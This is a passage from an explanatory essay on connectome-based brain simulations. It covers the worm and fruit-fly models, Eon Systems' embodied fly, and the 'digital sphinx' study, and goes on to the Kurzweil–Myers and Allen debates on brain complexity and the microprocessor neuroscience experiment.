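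Much of the difficulty is that the map shows where neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Suppose neuron A excites neurons B and C, and B also connects to C. Stimulating A makes C more active if B excites C, but may leave C silent if B strongly inhibits it, even though the wiring diagram is the same. The map also doesn't show how each cell responds to its input, which a modeller needs to know. In most of the worm's neurons, voltage rises and falls smoothly rather than in spikes, and transmitter release varies with it, so a single threshold can't describe these cells.

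Neurons also communicate outside the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the researchers expected from the wiring, partly because neurons release small proteins that drift to cells they don't touch.

Some of the signals that control crawling are carried by the bending of the worm's body. In 2012 Quan Wen and colleagues held the middle of a worm in a curved channel and found that the part behind it bent the same way. The motor neurons sense the bend just ahead of them and pass it on, so a model of the neurons alone would leave out part of the circuit.

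Modellers have tried to fill these gaps. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a detailed simulated body, but its simulated neurons haven't reproduced the worm's range of behaviour. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in Beijing connected a model of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food. They adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from live worms, so the result doesn't show that the wiring alone was enough to produce the movement.

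### A fly's brain with one adjustable number

The brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 139,000 neurons. Seung and the rest of the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of an adult female's brain in 2023. Software traced the neurons, as in the MICrONS project, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this connectome into a working simulation with very few additions:

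1. They represented each of 127,400 neurons as an integrate-and-fire unit. Every unit had the same threshold, leak and delays, which they took from earlier research on flies.
2. They made the strength of each connection proportional to the number of synapses in it.
3. They used a machine learning program's predictions of which transmitter each synapse releases. If most of a neuron's synapses seemed to release GABA or glutamate, they treated the neuron as inhibitory. They treated all other neurons as excitatory.
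4. They chose one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse. They set it at 0.275 millivolts so that a moderate sugar signal would make a particular motor neuron, MN9, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

Suppose an excitatory neuron contacts a second neuron through 100 synapses. A single spike gives the second neuron an input of 27.5 millivolts, but the input fades within a few milliseconds and the membrane responds slowly, so the neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The threshold for firing is 7 millivolts above rest. If another excitatory neuron with 100 synapses onto the same cell fires at the same moment, the voltage rises by about 8.7 millivolts and the cell fires. If the other neuron is inhibitory instead, the two inputs cancel out.

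Shiu and colleagues stimulated some of the model's neurons, without training it first, and observed which others became active. Their main test was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the part it feeds with, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger this movement. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight of them could activate MN9.

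The model also correctly predicted the results of experiments nobody had done. Flies have taste neurons called Ir94e that respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier research suggested that these neurons attract flies to salt. In the model, they suppressed feeding, though not completely when the sugar signal was strong. When the researchers then used light to activate the same neurons in live flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution but still responded to a strong one. Activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped the flies from responding even to the strong solution, as it had in the model.

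A test on grooming gives better evidence that the whole circuit matters. Touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae make the fly clean its antennae, partly through a neuron called aBN1. Two groups of these touch neurons connect directly to aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses strongly excited aBN1, and recordings from live flies showed the same, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups excite it. The other group also excites three apparently inhibitory neurons that connect to aBN1, which may explain the difference. When the researchers silenced those three neurons in the model, the group could activate aBN1. They had not yet tried this in flies.

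The researchers also shuffled the connection strengths at random. With the real strengths, a sugar signal activated MN9 in every run, but it did so in only one of 100 shuffled networks. This comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because they had tuned their free parameter to produce this response and apparently didn't retune it for each shuffled network. The predictions about Ir94e and aBN1 are more convincing because the researchers didn't tune anything to produce them.

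In live flies, activating a type of inhibitory neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, possibly because it silences another inhibitory neuron that normally holds the response back. The model doesn't reproduce this effect. Its neurons are all silent until something stimulates them, so there is nothing for Phantom to silence. The model's predictions also depend on whether connections are excitatory or inhibitory. When glutamate was treated as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. The model also leaves out hunger, learning and direct electrical connections between neurons, which don't show up in the microscope images.

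### What the 95% figure counts

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, has promoted the model as predicting motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The claim appears in the company's announcement of its simulated fly, excerpted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*. The figure most likely comes from a single experiment with yes-or-no answers, rather than from a measurement of how closely a simulated fly moves like a real one.

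In that experiment, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding area one at a time, both in the model and in live flies. They recorded whether MN9 fired in the model and whether any of the flies lifted the proboscis:

| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that they would not | 4 | 91 |

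The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%). Answering "no" every time would have been right about 92 (87%), because most of the types had no effect in live flies. The stronger result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do trigger the movement, with only one false alarm, which is impressive for an untrained model.

The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check. Excluding this experiment lowers the figure to 84%. These figures don't measure how well the model reproduces a movement, because it has no body and only outputs the firing of neurons. The researchers don't expect even the firing rates to be accurate.

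### Finding the missing numbers by training

A model in which all neurons are identical is unlikely to work for circuits that depend on precise timing, such as the one that detects motion. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) took the wiring of this circuit from connectomes and used training to find the properties of its cells.

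A fly's eye repeats nearly the same circuit across a grid of hexagons. Lappalainen and colleagues copied one version of this circuit, with 64 cell types, across 721 positions to build a model with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. They assumed that cells of the same type behave alike, which left 734 unknown parameters, including how quickly each cell type responds and how strongly a synapse between two given types acts. Without the connectome, they would have had to find more than a million parameters.

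They then trained the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film. A small additional network converted the cells' activity into an estimate, but it received their activity from only one moment. Detecting motion requires comparing at least two moments, so the simulated fly circuit had to make that comparison.

The researchers trained the model without recordings of neurons, so they could use such recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with 26 published studies. Experimenters had already established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the median prediction was right for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion. The simulated T4 cells used a variant of the delay-and-compare rule, in which excitation arrives quickly and inhibition from a neighbouring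 point arrives late. When an edge moves in the cell's preferred direction, the excitation arrives before the inhibition, but when the edge moves the other way, the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation.

But some versions performed the task almost as well with one type of cell responding to the wrong direction of motion. T4c cells respond to upward motion in real flies. They did the same in one group of trained models, which had an average error of 5.297, but responded to downward motion in another group, whose average error was 5.316, less than half a percent higher. All these models had the same wiring and had learned the same task, so without recordings from live flies, a modeller could easily have chosen the wrong one.

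Lappalainen and colleagues also tested whether both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the correct wiring and random values for the other properties still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but they predicted the cells' responses to motion poorly. Models that were trained with only a rough outline of which cell types connect made poor predictions overall. So the detailed connectome contributed to the result but wasn't sufficient by itself.

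Some researchers doubt that such predictions will hold for other cells. The Transmitter describes recordings by Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford in which pairs of visual cell types with similar connections often responded differently. Clandinin thinks connectome models can show roughly what an area does but are unreliable for individual cells.

### Eon's embodied fly

Feeding and grooming are good tests for a brain without a body, because they need relatively little feedback. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes evidence that antennal grooming runs largely on commands planned in advance rather than constant sensory correction. Walking depends more on the body, since the legs have to carry the fly's weight and send signals about their position back to the nervous system.

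Earlier simulated bodies could walk, but the virtual fly described in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* can also fly and steer by sight. For this model, Srinivas Turaga's group at the Janelia research campus in Virginia trained an artificial neural network to imitate the recorded movements of real flies. The network used no connectome data, although Turaga hoped to replace it with a connectome eventually.

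In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. The company presented it as a brain upload. It described the design in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is Shiu's model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. The program repeats the following cycle every 15 milliseconds:

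1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Dust, for example, activates the touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of them control turning, one controls forward speed, another starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn these signals into movements of the joints, which change what the fly senses next.

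The controllers in the last step can already produce walking because their designers trained them to imitate real flies. The brain model determines only when the simulated fly walks, how fast and in which direction. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's movement from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also means that watching the legs teaches us about the controllers rather than the connectome.

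Eon set by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. It used only a few of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A fly has about 1,300 of them, according to EPFL's *Fruit fly brain shows how simple commands turn into complex behaviors*. Eon also included Lappalainen's model of the visual system, but called its contribution "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Researchers had already connected that model to this body, according to EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate*.

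The company was much more cautious in its technical account than in its announcement, acknowledging that the fly didn't prove that wiring alone could produce an animal's full range of behaviour. Shiu said that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

Outsiders have had trouble checking even the more modest claims. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon released code for the brain model, which Shiu and colleagues had already published, but not for the new connection between brain and body. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blog post, describes connecting the available brain code to the same body in about three days. The resulting fly shuffled and hopped forwards, but nobody outside the company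 can tell how closely this resembles Eon's version. Turaga thinks a random network connected to the body in the same way might also have produced a walking fly.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team released a deliberately absurd simulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body and got the body to walk.

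The body has 148 sensors that measure the positions and movements of its parts. The researchers fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, ignoring whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. Activity then spread through the worm's connections, whose strengths stayed fixed. An artificial neural network took the activity of the worm's 140 motor neurons as input and controlled 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The researchers trained only this network. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and gradually adopts those that earn a higher score. Movements that resembled those of real flies scored higher.

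The legs moved realistically and stepped in the right order. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its entire body. Brunton and colleagues therefore conclude that nothing can be learned about either animal from the model, and that realistic movement doesn't show that a model works like the animal it imitates.

A simple calculation shows why almost any rhythmic network could do this job. Suppose a step takes one full cycle, and the activity of two neurons follows sin *t* and cos *t*. If a leg joint has to swing 20 degrees each way and lag a sixth of a cycle behind the first neuron, its angle should follow

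20 sin(*t* − 60°) = 10 sin *t* − 17.3 cos *t*

The trained network only has to multiply the first neuron's activity by 10 and the second's by −17.3, then add the results. With different multipliers for each joint, the same two neurons can produce swings of any size and timing in all six legs. Real walking is more complicated than a single sine wave, but the network can combine 140 signals from the worm instead of just two.

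*eLife* published three reviews of *The digital sphinx*, all of which welcomed the warning. But one reviewer doubted that the model was meaningless, because worms and flies both use circuits that generate rhythms, and the worm's neurons might have supplied a real rhythm that the trained network adapted to the fly's legs. Brunton and colleagues say the neurons were so rhythmic because the stepping legs kept sending them rhythmic signals. If so, the rhythm could have come from the trained network and the body, and the worm's neurons could have just passed it along.

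The experiment as published can't settle this. Brunton and colleagues claim that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but they didn't try one, and a reviewer asked them to replace or shuffle the worm's connectome. A harder question from the reviews is how the researchers would have found out that the model was useless if they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses sensibly, since the legs would have looked just as good.

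### Fly brains playing video games

Eon needed separate walking controllers partly because its connectome covered only the brain. Much of the circuitry that moves a fly's legs is in the ventral nerve cord, the rough equivalent of a spinal cord. In October 2025 a team led from Janelia posted a preprint describing a connectome of a male fly that includes both the brain and the nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons.

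Its release led programmers to post a burst of demonstrations on social media in September 2026. These showed fly connectomes playing the shooting game Doom, controlling a robot, and playing Beat Saber, in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault, a neuroscientist, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't use the connectome to get from sensation to action. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration acknowledged that it had overlearned a single song and couldn't play others, so it made little use of visual input. Other programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own connections during training.

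Changing the strengths of the connections weakens the argument more than adding a network at the end does. Once a program has adjusted the strengths to suit a game, they are no longer the fly's. The connectome then determines only which connections can exist, and that may not restrict the program much when it has tens of millions of synapses to adjust. Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations and thought some real science might come out of them, but he said clearly that nobody had uploaded a fly.

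### Testing whether the wiring does the work

The obvious control is to shuffle the connectome and retrain everything else from scratch. Without retraining, an output network trained on the signals from one set of neurons will probably fail with any other set, even if the original wiring wasn't special.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran a control of this kind. They placed the fly's connectome between two trained networks, one for the senses and one for the muscles, and also let the training adjust a set of properties for each neuron. They then trained three alternatives in the same way. One was a rewired connectome in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. The others were a completely random network and an ordinary artificial one. They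 measured how far the fly's body pointed away from the intended direction:

| Controller | Error walking straight | Error in a sharp turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly connectome | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8° | 13.9° |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random network | 12.1° | 125.4° |

The real connectome did best and learned fastest, so its structure helped. But the rewired fly also walked, so a video of the fly walking with the real connectome would not have shown that the wiring was responsible.

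It's also unclear which part of the structure helped. About a quarter of the fly's neurons release glutamate, which Jin and colleagues treated as excitatory, though Shiu's model worked better with it as inhibitory. The connectome still beat the alternatives when Jin and colleagues removed all the signs and synapse counts, so the advantage may come from the brain's broad layout, such as the separation between left and right, rather than from specific circuits. Shuffling connections only within each region or cell type would help distinguish these explanations.

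Another approach is to silence the same neurons in the model and in live flies and compare the effects. Silencing MN9 would stop Eon's fly from eating, but only because Eon programmed feeding to start when MN9 fires. The test is more informative for neurons several steps earlier, whose effects depend on the connectome. Shiu and colleagues tested their brain model's predictions about drinking this way. The model was right about five of the six neurons it predicted were necessary for flies to respond to water, and about four of the five it predicted were unnecessary. Eon's account of its embodied fly doesn't include a comparable test. Such a test would make no sense for the sphinx, because nobody could find the corresponding neuron in a fly.

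Modellers can also limit what the trained part can do. Lappalainen and colleagues gave their output network only one moment at a time, so that it couldn't detect motion without the fly's circuit. The equivalent for walking would be an output stage that can't produce a rhythm or coordinate the legs. With a connectome of the nerve cord, modellers could connect each motor neuron to the muscle it controls in a real fly and leave out the trained controller.

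They have not managed this yet, because they still have to identify many of the motor and sensory neurons, and the simulated muscles are crude. But a 2025 preprint by Sarah Pugliese and colleagues, including Brunton, used simulations of the nerve cord's connectome to find a small circuit that could generate the rhythm of walking. Experimenters can look for that circuit in live flies, silence its neurons and see whether the flies stop walking normally.

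## How complicated the brain's design is, and whether data brings understanding

Even a complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain lacks many of the numbers modellers need, and nobody has such a diagram of a human brain. Kurzweil still expects people to obtain the data and insight needed to model the human brain. One of his main reasons is that the brain's design fits inside the human genome, so it can't be hopelessly complicated.

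### Fitting the design into the genome

DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, so each letter takes two bits to record. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, which makes 6.4 billion bits, or 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive. One sequence of about 300 letters, called Alu, occurs roughly a million times. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that removing the repetition would leave 30 to 100 million bytes. In a 2010 talk he used 50 million, assigned half of that to the brain, and equated that half with about a million lines of code. His earlier Edge essay, *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, had put the useful content of the whole genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word.

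The compression step is doubtful. Kurzweil calls it lossless, meaning the original could be recovered exactly, so a compressor would have to record the differences that mutation has introduced between the copies of Alu. The best methods compress a single human genome to about 1.6 bits per letter, or 640 million bytes. A better way to defend a figure like his is to discard DNA that doesn't seem to matter instead of compressing it. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford estimated that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the human genome, and 8% of 800 million bytes is about 65 million.

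The argument works even with the genome's full 800 million bytes. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where each of 100 trillion synapses leads would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 trillion bytes, more than half a million times what the genome holds. The genome must instead contain rules that apply to many neurons at once. Kurzweil says these rules start with random connections and let the brain organise itself, and that the cortex and cerebellum repeat the same small circuits an enormous number of times.

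### Myers's objection

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers attacked the calculation after reading a press report of the talk. He wrote that the genome is only the data and the program is the development of the organism. Cells in a growing embryo signal to one another, respond to their surroundings and switch genes on and off, and the brain emerges from this process.

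One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a brain protein made of 184 amino acids. Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But RHEB helps control cell growth by activating one group of proteins and inhibiting another, and biologists learned this from experiments, not from its sequence. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to take an unknown protein's sequence and produce a complete description of what the protein does. He was right, although that year DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many proteins, which Myers had called an essential first step.

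Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed the genome as a way to reverse engineer the brain. He was answering people who thought a comparable program would need trillions of lines of code, and his point was only that the brain's design contains a limited amount of information. He also said that his timescale was two decades, not one as the press had reported.

In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) also rejected this version. He argued that if later interactions keep adding information to a process, measuring the seed that started it doesn't put an upper limit on the complexity of the result, just as counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show that Microsoft Word is simple. He agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each large pyramidal neuron is unique and that the differences matter.

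The neurologist Steven Novella agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he objected to Kurzweil's claim that the genome limits the information in a brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella wrote that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly and the language areas need exposure to language.

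### What a short description shows

The theory of description length helps to separate what each side got right. An object's description length is the length of the shortest program that makes a given machine produce it, so it depends on the machine. A thirteen-digit ISBN is enough to get *War and Peace* from a librarian, but someone without a library would need the whole text. For any two general-purpose computers A and B,

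*K*ᴬ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᴮ(*x*) + *c*

where *K*ᴬ(*x*) is the description length of *x* on A, and *c* is the length of a program that makes A behave like B. The number *c* is the same for every *x*, but it can be large.

The genome is a description for a fertilised egg growing inside a body. A computer can't read it that way, so a program that grew a brain from it would also need the rest of the system:

length of the program ≤ genome + egg and rules of development + input from the environment

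Kurzweil counts only the information in the genome. Myers is right that physical laws and chance also shape the brain, but the laws may not add much information, since those that govern cells take up little space when written down. A process that follows fixed rules from a fixed start adds no information beyond the rules, however complicated the result looks. For example, a program of a few lines can print a billion digits of π. Chance affects how a brain's wiring turns out, but if any of the likely outcomes would work, an engineer can use a random number generator. So the genome and the rules together do limit how much design there is, contrary to what Myers says.

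His comparison with the processor fails because programmers wrote Word and loaded it from outside. The brain's equivalent is what comes in through the senses. Researchers estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, one eye open for twelve hours a day delivers 20 trillion bytes in a year, or 25,000 times the content of the genome. Much of it is repetitive, but Novella is right that the genome puts no useful limit on the information in a developed brain. Kurzweil agrees that learning adds a lot, and says AI systems can learn too. This seems a fair answer if the visual cortex needs ordinary visual experience rather than a particular set of scenes, since engineers can give a machine a camera.

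Even so, Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code doesn't follow. A program that grew a brain from the laws of physics might be short, but nobody could run it, for the same reason that nobody could simulate a brain atom by atom. Engineers need a program that real computers can run. It could be longer than the genome, because proteins fold without instructions, while a programmer has to supply the folded shape or calculate it. It could also be shorter because, as Kurzweil points out, much of the brain's share of the genome keeps neurons alive and has nothing to do with how they process information.

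A short description can also be very hard to find. There are 2^(200 million) possible programs of 25 million bytes, too many for anyone to search through. Having the output doesn't always help either, since nobody can work out the rules of some hash functions from examples. The genome calculation is a good argument against the idea that evolution specified every synapse separately, but it is very little help in estimating how long people will take to discover the rules.

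### The genomic bottleneck

A later form of the idea uses the genome's small size to explain animal behaviour. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate rather than learned. Spiders hunt without being taught, and a foal walks within hours of birth. The wiring behind these abilities is too complex for the genome to list, so evolution has to compress it into rules short enough for the genome to hold. Zador calls this constraint a genomic bottleneck.

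Zador and colleagues tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave each artificial neuron a label. A second, much smaller network stood in for the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons and computed the strength of the connection between them. For example, if a thousand neurons each connect to a thousand others, the wiring has a million connection strengths. A small network that generates them all from 2,000 parameters compresses the wiring 500-fold.

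Zador and colleagues found that they could compress several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and that the resulting networks could perform almost as well before any further training as fully trained ones. On harder problems, compression also made networks better at learning new tasks, apparently because it preserved simple, reusable wiring patterns. This supports Kurzweil's view that a short set of rules can build a capable network. But Zador and colleagues found their rules by training on the tasks and scoring each attempt. Their method doesn't recover the rules behind an existing brain from a map of its wiring.

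### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded the Allen Institute, doubted that the necessary insight would arrive on Kurzweil's schedule. In a 2011 *Technology Review* essay, "The Singularity Isn't Near", he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's forecast that superhuman machines will have transformed civilisation by 2045.

According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They thought duplication would also require understanding, because someone with a perfect scan would still have to know how the parts behave. They compared working from a scan alone to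 trying to simulate a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy.

Allen and Greaves called their main reason the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each advance makes the next harder. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes Allen and Greaves as writing that evolution has refined every circuit in the brain individually, and that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They also thought that breakthroughs in neuroscience, such as the discovery that synapses can stay stronger for a long time after intense use, come irregularly.

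Scientific progress can make a subject simpler or more complicated, and research on nerves has done both. Hodgkin and Huxley replaced a confusing set of observations with four equations. But those equations describe one patch of membrane, and researchers have since found many more types of ion channel.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and *How to Create a Mind* contains a fuller version. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both essays at length. Allen and Greaves had pointed out that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which says that information technologies improve exponentially, isn't a law of physics. Kurzweil compares it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict how a gas behaves even though nobody can predict what any single molecule will do. But a thimbleful of gas contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules, while only a few companies make the most advanced computer chips,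 and they rely on many of the same suppliers. Kurzweil says that the strongest evidence for his law is the historical record.

Allen and Greaves also wrote that such laws can stop working. Kurzweil answers that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they switched to transistors, and the price of computing kept falling. This is a good answer about computing. To show that software improves as well, he cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But the researchers who achieved this knew exactly what problem they were solving, while neuroscientists often don't know what problem a circuit solves.

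Kurzweil's reply to the complexity brake relies on the genome. He says that if every circuit had its own design, the plan would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. He is right if Allen and Greaves literally meant that every circuit has its own design. But they could have said that circuits share a plan and come to differ through experience, as Kurzweil believes. A researcher would still have to work out both the shared plan and how experience changes the circuits.

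Kurzweil finally accuses his critics of a pessimism common among scientists, who are too focused on the next step to imagine the tenth. He points out that halfway through the fifteen-year Human Genome Project, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome, but finished about seven years later. Novella had explained the previous year why the brain might be different. The last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, but each gain in understanding the brain may be harder than the one before. If research tools double in power every year, and each additional 1% of understanding takes ten times as much work as the last, then each 1% takes about 3.3 years, the time tools need to become ten times as powerful. Exponentially better tools would produce only steady progress, and going from 10% to 60% would take 166 years.

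Novella meant his figure of ten as an illustration, and nobody knows the real one. It isn't even clear what would count as 1% of understanding a brain. AI Impacts similarly criticizes Allen and Greaves for not measuring progress in brain science well enough to show that it will be too slow. Neither side could tell how much work remained.

Kurzweil also said that Allen had misdescribed his plan, which was to extract the brain's methods rather than simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. That plan is more vulnerable to the complexity brake than simulation would be, because the brake can only slow a plan that requires understanding the brain.

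### Neuroscience on a microchip

Even unlimited data might not produce understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, a processor that people already understood completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical one. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections. The group's simulation, built from this map, gives the voltage on every wire at every moment and runs the original games.

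Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip, with far better data than anyone has from a brain:

- They disabled each transistor in turn, as a neurologist studies the effects of damage. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect on whether the games ran, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 affected only one or two games.
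- They compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed. Some transistors seemed to respond strongly to particular levels of brightness, as neurons in the visual system do.
- They averaged the activity over patches of the chip, as an electrode does in brain tissue, and found rhythms resembling those in brains.
- They sorted the transistors into types by their connections, as researchers do with neurons, although all 3,510 are of the same basic kind.
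- They reduced the activity of the whole chip to a few underlying patterns. Some of these matched real features, such as the clock that keeps the chip in step and the signal for reading from or writing to memory.

Each transistor does a small job in a circuit that adds numbers, stores them or decodes instructions, and one game may happen to need an operation that another doesn't. The first result therefore doesn't mean that the chip has a *Donkey Kong* transistor. An engineer would explain the chip in terms of these circuits, which the analyses didn't find. An earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), makes a similar point. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and finds that those with display problems have damaged video cards. This is true but doesn't explain how a video card draws a picture.

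A chip differs from a brain in ways that make some of these methods look worse than they are. It has little redundancy, so disabling one transistor can crash it, while brains lose neurons all the time without obvious effects. A clock keeps the whole chip in step, which makes unrelated transistors appear to act together. The chip's behaviour also depends on the program in its memory, so two games can use the same circuits for different purposes. Damage may more easily reveal the function of a brain area that has specialised in vision for millions of years.

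The experiment also left out much of what good neuroscientists do. Three commercial games are poor stimuli for finding a circuit that adds. An experimenter who suspected that the chip could add would make it add many pairs of numbers and look for transistors whose activity depended on the carried digit. Researchers worked out the delay-and-compare rule for motion in much this way, by proposing a rule and testing its odd predictions. But they could guess the rule because they knew that the circuit detects motion. They have no comparable guess for most of the cortex, and the standard methods could easily mislead them there. The controversy over the worm's brain that walked in a fly's body suggests that impressive behaviour can mislead them too.

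The chip is also evidence that a system can be copied without being understood as a whole. The Visual6502 simulation runs *Donkey Kong* because its transistors are connected correctly, and it would do so even if nobody knew which circuits did the adding. The group needed a complete map of the chip and a good model of one transistor, but not a theory of the whole chip. Kurzweil's objection to copying a brain without understanding it doesn't apply to the chip, because the group knew which details to record. The details that matter in a transistor are few and well known, and transistors are much alike.

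### Recording, mapping and molecular detail

Zanichelli and colleagues describe what researchers can now measure. Electrodes record every spike, but only from several thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging, which uses molecules that glow when a neuron is active, covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. It is usually too slow to separate individual spikes. Voltage imaging can separate them and has recorded from tens of thousands of neurons. No method has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

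Counting both the number of neurons and how often each is measured, the capacity of these recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. That is a doubling every two and a half years or so. Kurzweil expected the resolution of brain scanning to double every year, and although resolution is a different quantity, this kind of progress has clearly been slower. In a mouse, a million neurons is about 1.4% of the brain. In a person, even several thousand would be less than a ten-millionth, and doctors have to open the skull to place the electrodes. (In 2012 Kurzweil wrote that noninvasive scanners could already show individual connections forming and firing. Researchers could do something like this in mice, but through a window in the skull.)

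Mapping has advanced faster. Tracing the worm's nervous system cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. The table below multiplies the $100 figure by the number of neurons in larger brains and gives the size of the microscope images. The mouse and human image sizes assume 1.4 million billion bytes per cubic millimetre, the amount needed for a sample of human cortex in a 2024 study.

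| Brain | Neurons | Cost at $100 per neuron | Image data, in terabytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 | $14 million | about 100 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | 700,000 |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | 1.7 billion |

At today's prices, mapping a mouse brain would probably cost more than this, because mammalian neurons are large and intricate and people still have to correct the software's mistakes. But the price has fallen by a factor of 165, and another fall of that size would bring a human map down to about $50 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one way to get there. Each neuron would get its own combination of proteins as a barcode, so that software could match up the pieces of a broken branch without human help.

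A finished map would still lack most molecular detail, because electron microscopes reveal little about a synapse's transmitter and receptors or the channels in a neuron's membrane. Expansion microscopy might help by swelling the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. Coloured labels then show which molecules are present.

The most useful data would be a recording and a map from the same animal, as in the MICrONS project, but Zanichelli and colleagues write that such datasets are exceptionally rare. They expect maps of ever larger brains to become feasible while recordings from the same brains remain limited for the foreseeable future. Modellers would then have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on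 brain emulation.

### Which gaps matter for which aim

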